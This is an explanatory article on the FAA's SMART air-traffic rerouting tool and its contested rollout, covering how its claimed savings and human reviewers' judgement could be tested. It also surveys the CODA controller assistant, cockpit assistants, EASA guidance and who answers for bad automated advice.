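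SMART uses predictive models, not generative AI, according to *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI". House Democrats misjudged the tool when they warned that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault associated with chatbots. A predictive model does not make up text, but it can forecast a gap between two storms that then closes. If managers have already sent 20 flights towards that gap, controllers in the next sector will have to deal with them. The FAA therefore needs to test how SMART behaves when its forecasts are wrong.

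### From three airports to 22 centres in 50 days

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing the tool and so could not judge its effect on the workforce, according to the US public radio network NPR.

NATCA had not opposed the idea. In April its president, Nick Daniels, insisted that "humans will separate airplanes", but added that controllers lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). The FAA could therefore have consulted a union that already saw a need for the tool. However, NATCA's statement concerns the union's own role, so some controllers or traffic managers may still have tried SMART before the launch.

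On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered their questions. They wanted to see its safety evaluations, including how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment failure. They also asked about training, a planned 90-day evaluation, and the standards SMART would have to meet before the FAA expanded it (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Several sources had told the lawmakers that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

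Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked GAO for an audit to establish whether the FAA had measurable standards for SMART's safety and reliability, how it had trained staff, and why it had started in such busy airspace. Representative Don Beyer, a critic of the tool, asked for controllers' feedback and independently verified tests. An outside check would be particularly useful because the FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates its safety.

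The FAA went ahead and extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it announced that the tool covered all 22 en route centres. A 90-day evaluation would have run until 20 December.

The FAA defends the system by saying that people make every decision. Officials also told NewsNation, Davis's outlet, that they had tested the system in phases, trained employees and assessed the results before expanding it beyond the capital region. The announcement on 10 November did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated the system. They also cited reports that the agency might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said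 it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

The letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

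Expanding a planning tool early is less risky than expanding one that separates aircraft, because managers can reject the planning tool's advice and go back to their old methods. The stronger objection is that neither the 50 autumn days nor the full 90 would have included a summer thunderstorm season, and storms exposed the weakness in pFAST. The FAA could have made up for this by replaying recorded summer traffic through SMART and publishing the results.

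### How much has SMART saved?

The FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving each an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Over 50 days, that is between three and four flights a day, with total savings of about 30 hours of flying and roughly 14,000 gallons. The totals are small because the tool covered only a few regions for most of that time, so they are a poor guide to what it could save nationally.

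Use of the tool also seems to be concentrated on days with bad weather. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted SMART's reroutes in Atlanta on 4 November. If the airline and the FAA count reroutes the same way, those flights made up about a sixth of the 180 reroutes.

The average saving is hard to interpret because the FAA has not explained how it calculated the figure or what it compared the flights with, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) pointed out. Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original path. If the FAA relied on SMART's own forecasts, the estimated saving could be too high even if those forecasts are right on average.

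Suppose two routes always take the same time, but each forecast can be several minutes too long or too short. SMART recommends the second route only when the forecast saving is at least 10 minutes, but the real average saving is zero. This happens because the tool selects the cases where forecast errors most overstate the saving.

A simple trial could avoid this. The FAA could take 400 recommendations that reviewers had approved, put a random half into effect, and compare how long the flights took. If flight times typically differed from their schedules by about 20 minutes, the trial would measure the average saving to within about 4 minutes either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a 10-minute saving from none. Withholding a reroute would delay some passengers but would not put them in danger. The FAA should also count delays to other flights, since moving one aircraft onto a better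 route may slow those already using it.

### Do the reviewers exercise judgement?

Four stages of review protect against bad recommendations only if the reviewers examine the recommendations. The only public count of reviewers' decisions appears to come from Delta, which says FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent.

The eight rejections show that approval was not automatic, but not that reviewers rejected the right eight.

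The FAA could get better evidence by checking all the rejected recommendations, and a sample of the accepted ones, against the weather and traffic that followed. If the rejected routes would have worked as well as the accepted ones, the reviewers are adding little.

The agency could also plant bad recommendations in a replay of recorded traffic, where they could not affect a real flight. Reviewers would know that some were bad but not which. If they missed all 20 planted errors, their true catch rate would almost certainly be below 14 per cent, because reviewers who caught 14 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of missing every one. This test would be easier to make realistic than tests of urgent clearances, which nobody has yet run, because traffic managers have more time to think than controllers do.

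Records of normal work would help too, as long as they covered each stage separately.

| Record | Sign of mere approval | Sign of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each recommendation | A few seconds, however complex the route | Longer for unusual or uncertain cases |
| Reasons for rejection | None, or the same phrase each time | Specific facts, such as a runway closure SMART had missed |
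| Acceptance when staff are busy | Rises sharply | Stays close to normal, with some decisions postponed |
| Rejections at later stages | Almost none | Some, for local reasons that earlier reviewers could not know |

The last row matters because several reviewers may be no better than one. If three people each catch half of the poor recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in eight gets past all three. But if the second and third assume the first has already checked, half get through. The Atlanta figures describe recommendations that two groups had already seen, so a high acceptance rate could mean either that the earlier reviewers had removed the poor ones or that everyone was relying on someone else to check.

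### An assistant whose limits controllers set

A European project took nearly the opposite approach to SMART's and asked controllers what a machine should be forbidden to do. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe how they designed CODA, an assistant that takes on more routine work as the controller gets busier. Project Bluebird, by contrast, held workshops with instructors to decide what a program should have to prove in an exam.

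The researchers held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight controllers who were instructors at ENAC, the French civil aviation school, each with more than 15 years' experience. The researchers first asked the controllers about their current work and its difficulties, then about which tasks a machine might take over and which it must not.

As a result, controllers keep all conflict detection, conflict resolution and separation. CODA may handle jobs such as preparing a handover or a change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. It may suggest a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but not to keep two aircraft apart. It may not take over any task involving a flight in a suspected conflict.

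CODA works in three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs. In the second it offers to take a task and waits for the controller's approval. In the third it takes the task and tells the controller, who can veto it. The choice of mode depends on the traffic, the number of pending tasks and an estimate of the controller's mental state, which sensors could supply. CODA rates each as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and a short time ahead, and combines the two ratings:

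score = (weight now × rating now) + (weight ahead × rating ahead).

The two weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. For example, if the weights are equal and traffic is medium now but will soon be high, the traffic score is 2.5. That might be enough for CODA to offer help, but not to take over tasks by itself. To keep CODA from switching rapidly between modes, a score must stay above a threshold for a set time before CODA does more, and must fall below a lower threshold before it does less. If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable, CODA cannot enter the third mode.

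Controllers changed several features. They found that a separate column for unassigned tasks made the display harder to follow. They wanted CODA's actions marked on the radar screen, and five or six minutes' notice of a mode change, because it affects how they plan. They also preferred a single fatigue warning to constant readings about themselves.

The controllers complained most sharply about the prototype's 5-second veto window, which one called "much too short". They suggested 10 or 15 seconds. The MUFASA experiment in Ireland supports them. Controllers there had 15 seconds to respond to a suggestion and typically took five or six, so many would have missed a 5-second limit. The problem would be worse in practice, because CODA takes tasks without prior approval mainly when the controller is busy or tired. The CODA controllers also asked to be able to take back any task the system had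 not yet started, which would make the length of the veto window less important.

The workshops show how users can find a flaw before anyone builds the final product, but they are weak evidence about how well CODA works. Only two controllers attended each of the last two sessions, so the figure of 10 or 15 seconds is based on very few opinions. All eight controllers taught at the same school. Veyrié and colleagues present the results as design requirements, not as a test of performance. The controllers also excluded separation, the task that matters most to capacity. CODA could save time on routine work, but that would not show whether a machine can safely do more.

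### Assistants for pilots, and a checklist for designers

Pilots have taken part in similar work on the flight deck. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements for designers, grouped into eight areas ranging from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready for the system. Three design teams then tried the requirements on prototypes of the remote tower assistant and two systems for pilots.

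The first cockpit assistant helps a pilot flying alone who has been startled by a sudden event. Startle can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot's attention to the instruments that matter, and the pilot stays in charge. The second assistant helps a crew choose another airport when the weather closes their destination. It weighs factors such as runway length, fuel and passengers' connecting flights, and the crew can negotiate with it.

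The explanation pilots need from an assistant depends on how much time they have. A startled pilot has no time to read reasons, so designers have to confirm beforehand, with pilots in a simulator, that the assistant points to the right instrument. A crew with an hour of fuel left can ask why the assistant recommends one airport and notice that it has not accounted for a closed runway.

Licensed pilots and controllers took part in simulations of the prototypes. The trial of the requirements themselves found that they suited designs at different stages and that the teams accepted them, but it did not compare assistants built with and without them. The argument for using the requirements now is that waiting to learn from experience could lead to accidents. When airlines introduced cockpits with electronic displays, a series of accidents involving automation followed before designers and trainers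 adapted.

### What EASA asks of a team

EASA's 2024 guidance treats teaming as the middle of its three levels of AI, above assistance and below advanced automation. It divides teaming into *cooperation*, in which the system helps users achieve their own goals, and *collaboration*, in which the person and the system share a goal and can change how they divide the work as they go.

In the example of the two head-on airliners, a cooperating system might transmit the instruction to climb to 33,000 feet after the controller had chosen it. A collaborating system might detect that the controller was falling behind, offer to take over all routine handovers for ten minutes, and revise its plan if the controller refused.

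According to Veyrié and colleagues' summary of the guidance, developers of either kind of system must document how they divide tasks between the person and the machine, keep the person able to oversee the system, and provide understandable explanations in time to be useful. A collaborating system must also share a picture of the situation with its user and communicate as the division of work changes. This last requirement resembles the common ground that Klein and colleagues described in 2004.

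The guidance describes what EASA expects to see from developers, but binding approval still depends largely on rules written for conventional systems, such as the certification standard for the design of cockpit controls and displays. Those older rules are hardest to apply when a system moves from cooperation to collaboration. An assessor can check a fixed division of tasks once, but if the division changes during a shift, the assessor has to check the changes too. CODA's six ratings alone, each with three levels, can combine in 729 ways. Its designers therefore group these combinations with a short series of yes-or-no questions, so that a safety analyst can inspect a few rules instead of every case.

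EASA's teaming demands also begin at too high a level to cover a tool like SMART, which has caused the most public argument. SMART is American, so EASA's guidance does not apply to it. But EASA would probably class a tool that only recommends as assistance, which is below the level where the teaming demands begin, even though the tool's safety depends on how people treat its recommendations.

Developers are unsure how to put such demands into practice. JARVIS, a SESAR project, is building digital assistants for cockpits, control centres and airports. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) report on a 25-minute workshop with 20 of the project's developers, managers and other specialists. Participants raised interface design most often, then trust. Some asked whether they wanted a teammate or "just a tool", and said their present systems were closer to a clever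 source of information.

This survey covered people who build assistants, not those who will use them. The organisers also gave a badge to the discussion group that listed the most problems, so how often a topic came up is a poor guide to its importance. But the workshop shows that developers were still asking how to measure good teamwork, which regulators would need to know before they could require it.

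### Who answers for bad advice?

Suppose SMART recommends a route between two storms, the gap closes, and too many aircraft crowd into one sector. By then FAA specialists, the command centre, a local manager, a dispatcher and a captain may all have accepted the route. The lawmakers asked in October how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident, but the agency has not answered publicly.

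Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that the machine "never makes a decision" and that the human traffic manager is the judge. EASA's guidance similarly keeps the user accountable for systems at its first two levels. This makes responsibility clear and gives the user a reason to check the advice.

Blaming users is less fair when they could not have known that the advice was wrong. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that pilots cannot be trained to follow how a complex AI system reaches an answer unless designers add a layer of explanation. If SMART had lost one of its weather feeds without showing this on its screen, the local manager could reasonably have accepted the route.

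A fairer division of responsibility would depend on what each party knew and could have changed. The manager would answer for approving a route through a storm plainly visible on the screen, and the developer for software that kept using old weather data without a warning. The FAA would answer if it had put the tool into service without testing for that fault, or had given managers more recommendations than they could check. Several of these failures could contribute to the same incident.

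The law may divide responsibility differently, but courts have had little occasion to decide what a controller is liable for after accepting a bad clearance suggested by a tool, because no tool in daily use suggests clearances to controllers. The JARVIS developers asked who would be responsible if automation suddenly failed, and left the question open. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that human operators are now responsible for safe operations, but may not be solely responsible as systems become more autonomous.

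Until the rules are clearer, users may protect themselves by accepting advice they doubt, which weakens the human check on the automation. IFATCA expects that a controller who wrongly rejected a machine's advice would be held liable. Managers using SMART also have a reason to accept its reroutes, because they may have to explain the delay to an airline if they reject one, but share the decision with everyone else who approved it if they accept.

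Providers can reduce this pressure before an accident by agreeing with controllers and pilots that a reasonable rejection will not count against them. Providers can also record what each reviewer saw, which warnings appeared and how long they had to decide. Investigators would need those records to tell a careless approval from one that any competent person would have given.
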